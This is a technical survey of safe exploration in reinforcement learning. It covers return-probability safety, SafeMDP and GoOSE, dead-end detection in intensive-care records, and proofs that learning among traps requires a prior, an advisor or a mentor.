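Computing a shield requires a model of what each action can do, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn that model by acting. The fixed-point algorithm can rule out "descend" on Ridge only because it is given the full list of transitions. A rover that has never left Ridge doesn't know where descending leads. It could find out by descending, but it would then be on Slope and unable to use what it had learned.

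Ordinary exploration methods encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2001, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every action whose effects it doesn't yet know well. On Ridge, an untried "descend" would carry a bonus of 30. The proofs that such methods learn efficiently assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter learning to fly, which can't undo a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much.

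An agent that starts with no information can't be sure of avoiding irreversible mistakes, as the next section explains. Safe exploration methods therefore give the agent something to rely on from the start, such as a safe place to begin, records of past failures or a person who can help.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. The user picks a home state and a safety level δ, such as 0.98. At a random time, the user recalls the agent, which switches from its exploration policy to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy gets the agent home with probability at least δ. In their main version, the user recalls the agent at each step with probability 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.999 the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

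The agent doesn't know the true transitions, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each model that might be correct. δ is an average over that belief. Suppose two tracks lead off Slope, one back to Ridge and the other into Crater, and the rover thinks the two possible arrangements are equally likely. Both models contain a way home, so averaging the best chance of return in each would wrongly give 1. The rover must pick a track without knowing which model is true, so its chance of returning is 0.5.

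A planner also can't replace the belief with a single averaged model. Suppose a rover is in a gully whose side is either always climbable or never climbable, with probability 0.5 each. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.5, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to escape. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all later ones fail too, so the chance of escape is 0.5.

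Finding the best δ-safe policy exactly is NP-hard. The proof encodes 3SAT, a well-known NP-hard problem, as the rover's journey home. At each stage the rover must choose one of three passes, and each pass is open only if a hidden yes-or-no fact has the right value. The same fact can control several passes, so a route has a chance of working only if it never needs one fact to be both true and false. Deciding whether such a route exists is equivalent to solving 3SAT.

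Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the averaged model after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated chance of return. For a move that either always or never works, with probability p of working, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. The estimated chance v of getting home by that move then satisfies

v = p + (1 − p)v − 2p(1 − p)

which gives v = 2p − 1. In the gully, where p is 0.5, the estimate is 0, and at p = 0.8 it is 0.6. The method thus doubles the true probability of getting stuck. They prove that the corrected estimate never exceeds the true chance of return under the belief, so every policy that passes the test is δ-safe, although the test also rejects some safe policies. The planner first finds the best way home from every state, then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step,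 because each step brings new information.

They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover in a 2 km by 1 km area divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. It started with a height map from orbit and measured nearby heights more accurately as it drove. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) each version removed in 15,000 steps.

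| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without the safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it explored more with the constraint, even at the strictest setting. A constraint of 0.98 on the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as no constraint. These figures come from one stretch of terrain, where a safety level of 1.0 was impossible.

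The rover needs a sound belief about the terrain before it starts, and it must be able to learn about a square without driving onto it. The guarantee fails if the orbital map gives the wrong heights with high confidence.

### Growing a region from a safe start

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), starts from a small area known to be safe and extends it by measurement. It assumes that moves are deterministic and that the agent already knows where each one leads. The agent doesn't know the safety margin at each place, which must never fall below a threshold h. The algorithm also needs a smoothness assumption, a limit L on how much the margin can change per metre. Without this limit, the agent could infer nothing about the next place from a measurement at the current one.

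SafeMDP repeats four steps:

1. It computes a range for the margin at every place, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements. The range has a lower end l and an upper end u.
2. It classifies a place s as safe if the current region contains some place s′ with l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. It adds s to the region if the agent can also reach s in one move from the region, and can get back to the region through places classified as safe.
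4. It looks for places in the region where a high reading could show that new ground is safe, travels to the one with the widest range by the shortest safe path, and measures the margin there.

For example, let the threshold be 0 and let the margin change by at most 1 per metre. The region contains only the rover's camp, A, where the margin is between 2.2 and 2.6. There are four other places, B, C, D and E. The rover can drive back and forth between A and B and between B and C. It can drop over a ledge from A to D, but the only way out of D leads through E to B.

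| Place | Distance from A | Lowest possible margin | One move from A? | Safe way back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 m | 1.2 | yes | yes | added |
| C | 2 m | 0.2 | no | yes | not yet |
| D | 1 m | 1.2 | yes | no | not yet |
| E | 2.5 m | −0.3 | no | not classified as safe | not yet |

The rover drives to B and finds a margin between 2.1 and 2.5. Since E is 2 m from B, the margin at E must be at least 0.1, so E is safe. The rover now has a safe way out of D, through E to B, so D joins the region along with C, although the rover has learned nothing new about D itself.

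Safety here depends heavily on the smoothness limit. If the margin could actually change by 3 per metre, the reading at A would guarantee only 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 at B, so even the first move could be unsafe.

SafeMDP adds states to its region, whereas the fixed-point algorithm deletes them. SafeMDP is also stricter in requiring that the rover be able to come back. If a one-way drop led to a plateau where the rover could survive forever, the plateau would belong to the viability kernel, but SafeMDP would not send the rover there.

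Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the agent never visits an unsafe place during the whole run. The agent also finds, in a finite number of measurements, every place it could safely reach and classify with readings of a given accuracy. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level applies to each new plan separately, so the total risk over 15,000 plans could be far higher than 2 per cent.

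The experiment used a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a crater and a steep hill, divided into one-metre squares. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. A version without the return check quickly got stuck, and a version that checked only for a way back attempted an unsafe slope. A third version, which measured the most uncertain safe place even if a reading there could not extend the safe region, stayed safe but explored much less of the area.

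Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ranges in this test than the proof requires, to avoid excessive caution. Their formula gives ranges that extend about 1.4 standard deviations each way, so the true value at any one place would fall below its range about 8 per cent of the time even if the model was right. They also used these ranges instead of the limit L to classify places as safe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this test, although the test supports the method in practice.

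*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) criticises much of the field for assuming known or deterministic transitions and strong smoothness, or for failing to guarantee safety during exploration. SafeMDP makes all of these assumptions, so it would suit a rover that always moves as commanded but not one that sometimes slips.

### Exploring only what the task needs

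SafeMDP maps the whole safe region even if the agent only needs to cross it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with an algorithm called GoOSE, for "goal-oriented safe exploration". An ordinary planner, which need not consider safety, proposes a destination. GoOSE lets the agent go there if the place is safe under its most pessimistic estimate. If the place is unsafe even under the optimistic estimate, GoOSE removes it from the options and the planner proposes another. Otherwise, the agent takes measurements that could help determine whether the place is safe, preferably near a promising route to it.

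GoOSE also applies the classification rule repeatedly between measurements. In a chain of 100 places where each one's lower bound proves the next one safe, SafeMDP needs 99 rounds to add them all, while GoOSE needs one.

In 64 simulated journeys at 16 sites on Mars, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30 per cent of the measurements that SafeMDP needed. Its exploration cost was 12.7 per cent of SafeMDP's, and its computing time per round was 37.8 per cent. Another method, SEO, had an exploration cost of only 0.7 per cent of SafeMDP's, but it took over five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each round and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. GoOSE still assumes a safe start, smoothness and known moves.

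### Limiting actions by their danger

Without a known safe region or smoothness limit, an agent may still be able to learn from failures. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) examines how long exploration takes. When dead ends surround the route to a distant reward, an agent that explores at random almost never reaches it. On a bridge ten steps long, where half the actions at each step lead over the edge, such an agent crosses once in 1,024 attempts on average.

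The security condition limits how often a policy may choose an action, based on how likely the action is to lead to a dead end. For every λ between 0 and 1, if an action leads to a dead end with probability at least 1 − λ, the policy must choose it with probability at most λ. For example, if an action leads to a dead end 80 per cent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

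To apply the condition, the agent learns a second value function alongside its ordinary one. The reward is −1 for ending in an undesired final state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The optimal value q(s, a) is then minus the lowest probability of failure after action a, and a policy is secure if

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + q(s, a)

for every action. For the rover, "descend" has a value of −1, however long the slope, so its limit is 0.

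A secure policy can still fail. If "descend" reaches Slope only 10 per cent of the time, its limit is 0.9. A rover that picks one of its three actions uniformly at random on Ridge meets that limit, yet it slides off after 30 visits on average. The limits can also be impossible to meet. If an agent's only two actions lead to failure with probabilities of at least 0.8 and 0.7, it may choose them with probabilities of at most 0.2 and 0.3. These limits add up to 0.5, but the probabilities of choosing the two actions must add up to 1.

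### Dead ends in intensive care

An agent can estimate these values by failing repeatedly in a video game, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the tests in 2019. A hospital can't experiment this way, but it has records of past deaths. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection; 1,881 of them died. The researchers looked for medical dead ends, conditions from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows.

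They divided each stay into four-hour steps and the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. One network estimated the lowest achievable probability of death after each treatment, which is the security condition's value with the sign reversed. As a check, a second network estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. They aimed to warn doctors about treatments to avoid, which requires less data than finding the best treatment.

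In theory, the estimated probability of death in a dead end is exactly 1, but the researchers raised a red flag when the median estimate across the 25 treatments reached 0.25 for death and fell to 0.75 for recovery. They chose these thresholds because they gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. A red flag is therefore a warning of high risk, and the researchers caution against reading it as a precise dead end.

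They tested the flags on 2,942 patients whose records they hadn't used for training. A red flag lasted more than eight hours for 32.6 per cent of those who died and 0.5 per cent of survivors. That is roughly 92 people who died and 13 who survived, so about one in eight of them can't have been in a dead end, because they survived. The red threshold marked as harmful more than 12 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent.

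The researchers also examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a more sensitive warning). Of these, 77 survived. Estimates for survivors and nonsurvivors were similar until the flag and then diverged. Doctors had on average given treatments that scored worse than the fifth-best of the 25 options, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to some patients reaching a dead end.

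Retrospective records can't establish this. Doctors choose treatments based on a patient's condition, including signs the database may not contain, so a drug given mainly to patients who are getting worse can look dangerous even if it helps. The records also contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely tried, and nobody can go back to collect more. The definition of death also covers patients close to death who asked to stop treatment or came off life support. The network learns that their condition led to death, although nobody found out whether more treatment would have worked. Fatemi and colleagues leave the causal question to later work, and hadn't tested the method at a second hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice.

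In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) aimed for earlier warnings. Their version estimates the distribution of a treatment's outcomes and scores the treatment by the average of the worst fraction α of those outcomes. If a treatment leads to death 5 per cent of the time, its ordinary value is −0.05. At α = 0.1, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so its score is −0.5. They also added a training penalty that stops the network from overrating treatments missing from the records.

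On 6,188 patients from a newer database, the new version raised warnings an average of about 10 hours earlier, but it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin. A better comparison is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates patients who died from survivors across all thresholds. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Training | Ordinary value | Worst-case score |
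|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The worst-case score probably doesn't explain the improvement in its column. Every outcome in this model counts as either −1 or 0, so with exact estimates, the size of the worst-case score would be the probability of death divided by α, capped at 1. It would rank patients in the same order as the ordinary value, apart from ties, and the area couldn't rise. The improvement must therefore come from how the networks learn, and adding the penalty to the older method achieves most of it.

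### Recovery policies learned from past failures

Recorded failures can also help protect an agent that is still exploring. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a recovery policy on existing data before the agent starts exploring. A separate task policy then learns by trial and error, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy chooses an action that looks too dangerous.

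The main change Zhang and colleagues make to earlier work is to judge an action's danger by whether the recovery policy could still avoid failure afterwards. In Recovery RL, an earlier method, the test was whether the agent would stay safe if the task policy carried on. An untrained task policy crashes from almost anywhere, so this test blocks far too much. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a learner driver who concludes from a few accidents that narrow roads are impossible, although the learner can keep practising there if an expert can take the wheel in time.

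They prove that this test blocks exactly the moves into dead ends if transitions are deterministic, the recovery policy is optimal and every dead end leads to failure within H steps. The estimated danger, discounted by γ, must stay below γᴴ. This threshold is tiny when H is large, which causes the same precision problem as the operator of El-Hajj and colleagues. The data must include failures as well as safe runs, so some earlier system must already have had the accidents.

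### Asking for help

Some mistakes are irreversible for the agent but easy for a person to undo. A robot arm that pushes a mug off the table can't pick it up from the floor, and its training stops until someone notices. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method in which the agent learns to recognise and avoid such situations, and requests help when it gets stuck.

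The helper resets the robot and labels its past states as reversible or irreversible. Labelling every state would take too long, but once the robot enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible until the reset. The helper therefore only needs to find the first irreversible state, and can do so by binary search, labelling the middle state of the run first and halving the remaining part with each label. A run of 100,000 steps takes about 17 labels.

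A network learns from these labels and requests a reset when it rates the current state as less than 50 per cent likely to be reversible. The labels also change the Q-values. PAINT gives any action that leads to an irreversible state the value

(r_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

where r_min is the lowest reward and ε is a small positive number. This equals a reward slightly below the minimum on every step forever. If a helper labelled Slope as irreversible, "descend" would be worth −10 at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, however long the slide took, and the rover would prefer to survey. The helper's label replaces the designer's calculation that Slope is a dead end.

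Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. In a maze with trenches, it needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while two safe-learning methods needed a label for every state. A mug-sorting robot needed 80 resets and a peg-inserting robot needed 124, or about one every 25,000 steps. Requests for resets became less frequent as training went on. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a version that received a label at every step.

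The network can misjudge states it has rarely seen. In the maze, it labelled everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. That did no harm because the agent didn't need those places, but it could matter if the goal moved. If the network instead labels an irreversible state as reversible, the agent's next request for help is delayed, because the agent doesn't ask when its state is labelled reversible.

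The definition of "reversible" is also loose, since any chance of getting back is enough. A state with a one-in-a-thousand chance of return qualifies, although it would fail Moldovan and Abbeel's test at any useful safety level. PAINT also learns to recognize irreversible states by entering them. This is acceptable when a person can put the mug back on the table, but not for the rover, which nobody can retrieve from Crater.

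## What can be guaranteed when traps are unknown

If an agent has no safe starting region, no sound belief about its environment and no helper, its first move may be a permanent mistake, and no learning algorithm can prevent that.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B. In the first environment, A gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on, and B gives 0 on every step. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can't tell the two environments apart before its first move, so any policy picks A with the same probability p in both.

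Over T steps, the expected regret against a policy that knows the environment is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 in both, and no policy has a better worst case. After the first move, the agent knows which environment it is in, but its choices no longer matter.

Removing an action doesn't help, because the designer doesn't know which one to remove. Deleting A is the same as setting p to 0, which gives a regret of T in the first environment. The fixed-point algorithm can't be used to choose the action either. If the designer pools the two models and treats permanent zero reward as failure, both actions may lead to failure, so the algorithm deletes the starting state and the kernel is empty.

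Learning theorists call a class of environments learnable if a single learning method's average regret per step goes to zero in every one of them as the run gets longer. A class that contains both environments above isn't learnable. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes this point with a similar pair, and defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the length of the run.

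By this definition, "descend" leads the rover into a trap, because the rover then forgoes a reward of 2 per step forever, even though "descend" is the best action at γ = 0.9. Unlike the failure set, traps depend on the rewards. If Crater gave a reward of 3 per step, it would still be a failure state but no longer a trap.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rule out traps. Some assume that the environment is ergodic, and others assume that the agent is reset at the start of each episode. Still others measure performance only from the agent's current state, so a rover in Crater counts as successful because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low regret in episodic settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

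Knowing part of the model isn't always enough to avoid linear regret. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies environments in which a wrong move can be impossible to undo, and its methods require knowing only which states each action can lead to. An agent can use this to tell which moves are one-way, but not which one leads to more reward. If A and B lead to two separate states with unknown rewards, the possible transitions are the same in both environments, and an agent with a single run still has a regret of T/2.

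### Agents that must try everything

Judging an agent only from its current position avoids the two-environment argument, because every policy in those environments is optimal after the first move. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard has dangerous consequences.

The setting includes every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment never restarts. The value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current history goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes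 to zero.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but its reward can't stay near the maximum forever.

Under these conditions, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try every computable plan from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. For any number of steps m, it follows each plan for m steps from each such situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

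The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries the plan nine times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so it sees the same things and acts the same way in both environments. But in the second, a value of 1 is always available, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. That gap doesn't go to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

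In the rover example, surveying forever has a value of about 0.07 if we divide the rewards by 30. A rover that never descends can't rule out an environment in which Slope leads to the maximum reward forever. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment, it must eventually descend, but in the real one it then slides from Slope into Crater.

The main theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops having recurring, recognisable chances to bring it about. Suppose, for example, that a plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tried it from a recurring situation. The agent would survive N separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. At ε = 0.01, this is about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 attempts, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents,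 the theorem covers only chances that recur in a positive fraction of steps.

Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent is destroyed". They leave destruction undefined because the theorem holds for any event. They call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible, reasoning that a person or an autopilot unable to cause its own destruction would have lost most of its normal abilities. They acknowledge that this description doesn't fit a chess program.

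An agent can be "incapacitated" in the theorem's sense without being harmed. If the operators fence off Crater, the rover can no longer fall into it, and the theorem still holds. The theorem also puts no limit on how long destruction can take. An asymptotically optimal agent may explore less and less often, and its designer might not worry about a destruction that takes a billion years.

The result depends heavily on how many environments the guarantee covers. The proof requires the agent to consider it possible that the tenth attempt at a useless plan brings permanent bliss. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that rules out such environments in advance, but that agent has no guarantee if it is actually in one. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have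 had to jump to find out.

The paper discusses three asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed: Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson Sampling Agent. All three end up destroyed or incapacitated, with or without the No Heaven assumption.

### Weighing the risk under a prior

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a prior probability to each possible environment and maximises its expected reward under that prior. It explores only when the expected benefit outweighs the risk. In the two-environment example, an agent that gives the first environment a probability of 0.9 chooses A. Its expected regret under the prior is 0.1T, the lowest possible, but its regret is T if the second environment is the real one.

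Such an agent may stop exploring, as another example from Cohen and colleagues shows. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 that time never comes. The probability that action 1 pays from the very first step is 1/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

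which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. Suppose the agent tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that action 1 will never pay is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore does better to take action 0 forever, even though action 1 might start paying on the next step. It gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best action, and in exchange it can leave a dangerous action alone.

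The quality of a Bayes-optimal policy's decisions depends entirely on the prior. A rover whose prior gives almost no weight to craters will descend, and Bayes-optimality gives no guarantee in environments where the prior is wrong. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard when the numbers of states and hypotheses can grow.

Some priors that contain traps are still learnable, because the agent can use safe tests to learn about the danger, as the rover does when it tests its winch from Ridge. As the agent repeats such tests and rules out hypotheses, more actions become safe under all those that remain. But it may run out of safe tests before it has learned enough. Deciding in general whether a prior is learnable is also NP-hard.

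### Letting an advisor act

In Kosoy's approach, the agent either acts itself on each step or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the choice and the resulting state.

The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

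Delegating once to the advisor solves the two-environment problem. The advisor must choose A in the first environment and B in the second, so its choice both avoids the trap and reveals which environment the agent is in.

The advisor doesn't need to perform well. An advisor that surveyed 1 time in 20 on Ridge and otherwise returned the rover to Base would qualify there for any ε below 0.05. In an environment with only one state, and therefore no traps, even an advisor that acts at random can qualify. The agent is supposed to outperform the advisor, and Kosoy notes that always delegating could make regret grow in proportion to the length of the run.

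The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one specifies both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm divides time into intervals and works as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes the action itself, and otherwise it delegates.
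3. It updates its beliefs after each step and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Since the advisor never enters a trap, an action that passes the check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The algorithm may drop the true hypothesis, but the threshold makes this unlikely.

If H = 1/(1 − γ) is the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead, regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). For H = 10,000 these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. But the bound for each individual hypothesis also contains a factor of N^(3/2) for N hypotheses, which is 1,000 for N = 100. Unless the other constants are small, the bound is then useful only when H exceeds about a trillion. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible. The current result proves that an agent can learn among traps with a little help,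 but it doesn't show that the agent learns quickly.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, for the full class of computable environments. When Mentee explores, a mentor chooses its actions; otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The probability of deferring to the mentor rises with the expected information gain. Mentee's prior over the environment and the mentor's policy has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

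With probability 1, Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, provided the discounting doesn't make Mentee look ever further ahead as it ages. But this comparison starts from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has already driven into Crater, a mentor who took over would do no better, so Mentee still meets the standard. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself while maximising reward if its beliefs about an unfamiliar action are wrong.

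Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

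### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set reward aside and look only at survival. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as a sensor reading, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product

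μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

Small risks accumulate, so a falling average risk isn't enough. If the probability of catastrophe in each round is 1/√T, the average goes to zero as T grows, which meets the usual standard for success. But at T = 10,000 the agent has practically no chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

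The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which limits the harm from using the mentor's answer for one input, x′, at a different input, x. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of surviving that round differs from what the mentor's own choice at x would give by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, the task is provably impossible in general. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that in some environments the agent is almost certain not to survive even though the mentor is certain to.

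The proof divides the input range, from 0 to 1, into equal sections. One of two actions is correct in each section, and a query in one section reveals nothing about the others. The correct action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is equally safe only at the section's edges and gets more dangerous towards the middle, as fast as local generalization allows.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries over a million rounds. At least 90 per cent of the sections never receive a query, and the agent can only guess in those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

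The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee both a low query rate and a high chance of survival when the mentor's policy may be arbitrarily complex. Because the number of sections in the worst case grows with the length of the run, the theorem doesn't imply that an agent in one fixed environment must keep asking at the same rate forever.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The positive result assumes a limit on how complex the mentor's policy can be. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must meet one of two conditions.

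The first uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Consider rules of the form "descend only if the slope is gentler than some angle". For any single slope, some rule allows descent and another forbids it. But for two different slopes, no rule allows the steeper and forbids the gentler, so the VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated on a small set of values.

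The second condition applies when an opponent chooses the inputs. It requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. The dimension is infinite for the slope rules if the angle can take any value in a range, because the opponent can keep picking angles closer to the threshold.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently. This limits the number of mistakes. The algorithm also asks whenever the current input is unfamiliar, meaning far from every input where the mentor chose the proposed action in an earlier query of this kind. This limits how dangerous any single mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret and the query rate then both go to zero.

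Without local generalization, one mistake could be fatal however familiar the input looked. The paper proves that no agent could then meet both goals, even when the VC dimension is finite.

### Irreversible dynamics

In the 2024 model, an agent's actions are evaluated without regard to the states they lead to. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the mentor would have chosen permanent reward and the agent chose the trap, the agent's regret includes the reward lost at every later step.

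The same algorithm works for the extension. One version of the survival model adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. If total regret in this version is at most δ for every suitable payoff function, then the probabilities of the agent's states at any step differ from the mentor's by at most δ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this difference reduces total reward by at most δT over T steps. The agent may also lose some reward by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, but the proof bounds this loss too. Since δ goes to zero as T grows, so does the average regret per step.

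How fast this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The bound on the query rate shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants:

| Dimensions n | Query rate after a million steps | Steps needed for a 1% query rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, so an agent might need fewer queries in practice. But with ten dimensions, a robot could ask for help on about half of its first million steps and still be within the theorem's limit. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that existing data could replace many queries.

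The agent must also measure exactly how far a new state is from the ones it has asked about. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a measure that uses only size would mislead the agent by treating spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. Recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an unsolved problem in machine learning.

### What each response needs

| Response | What the agent needs | What it achieves |
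|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | a good prior and a great deal of computation | highest expected reward under the prior |
| Delegation (Kosoy) | a finite list of hypotheses; an advisor that never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | near-optimal reward |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | a prior that includes the mentor's policy; a mentor whose exploration is safe | eventually at least the mentor's value from the current position |
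| Asking, survival only (Plaut and colleagues) | a learnable policy class; local generalization | nearly the mentor's chance of survival |
| Asking, with reward (Plaut and colleagues) | the same, with transitions that also generalise | nearly the mentor's average reward |

With the last two methods, the agent never observes rewards and aims only to match the mentor. If the rover's mentor always stays at Base, the rover will learn to stay there too, and will never discover that surveying earns twice the reward. Kosoy's agent could learn to survey from an advisor that does so only occasionally, but that advisor must never enter a trap. The methods of Plaut and colleagues accept any mentor in the policy class. However, their guarantee doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is reckless, because an agent that fails as often as its mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody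 can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

### How much the mentor contributes

These results move much of the problem to the mentor. A mentor who never enters a trap in any state already acts as if it knew the admissible actions everywhere, which is what the agent was supposed to find out. The proofs also require the mentor to give sound answers in situations that the agent may reach but the mentor would never have got into. All these models assume that the environment waits while the mentor responds, whereas a driver who takes over a car half a second before a collision has to respond while the car is still moving.

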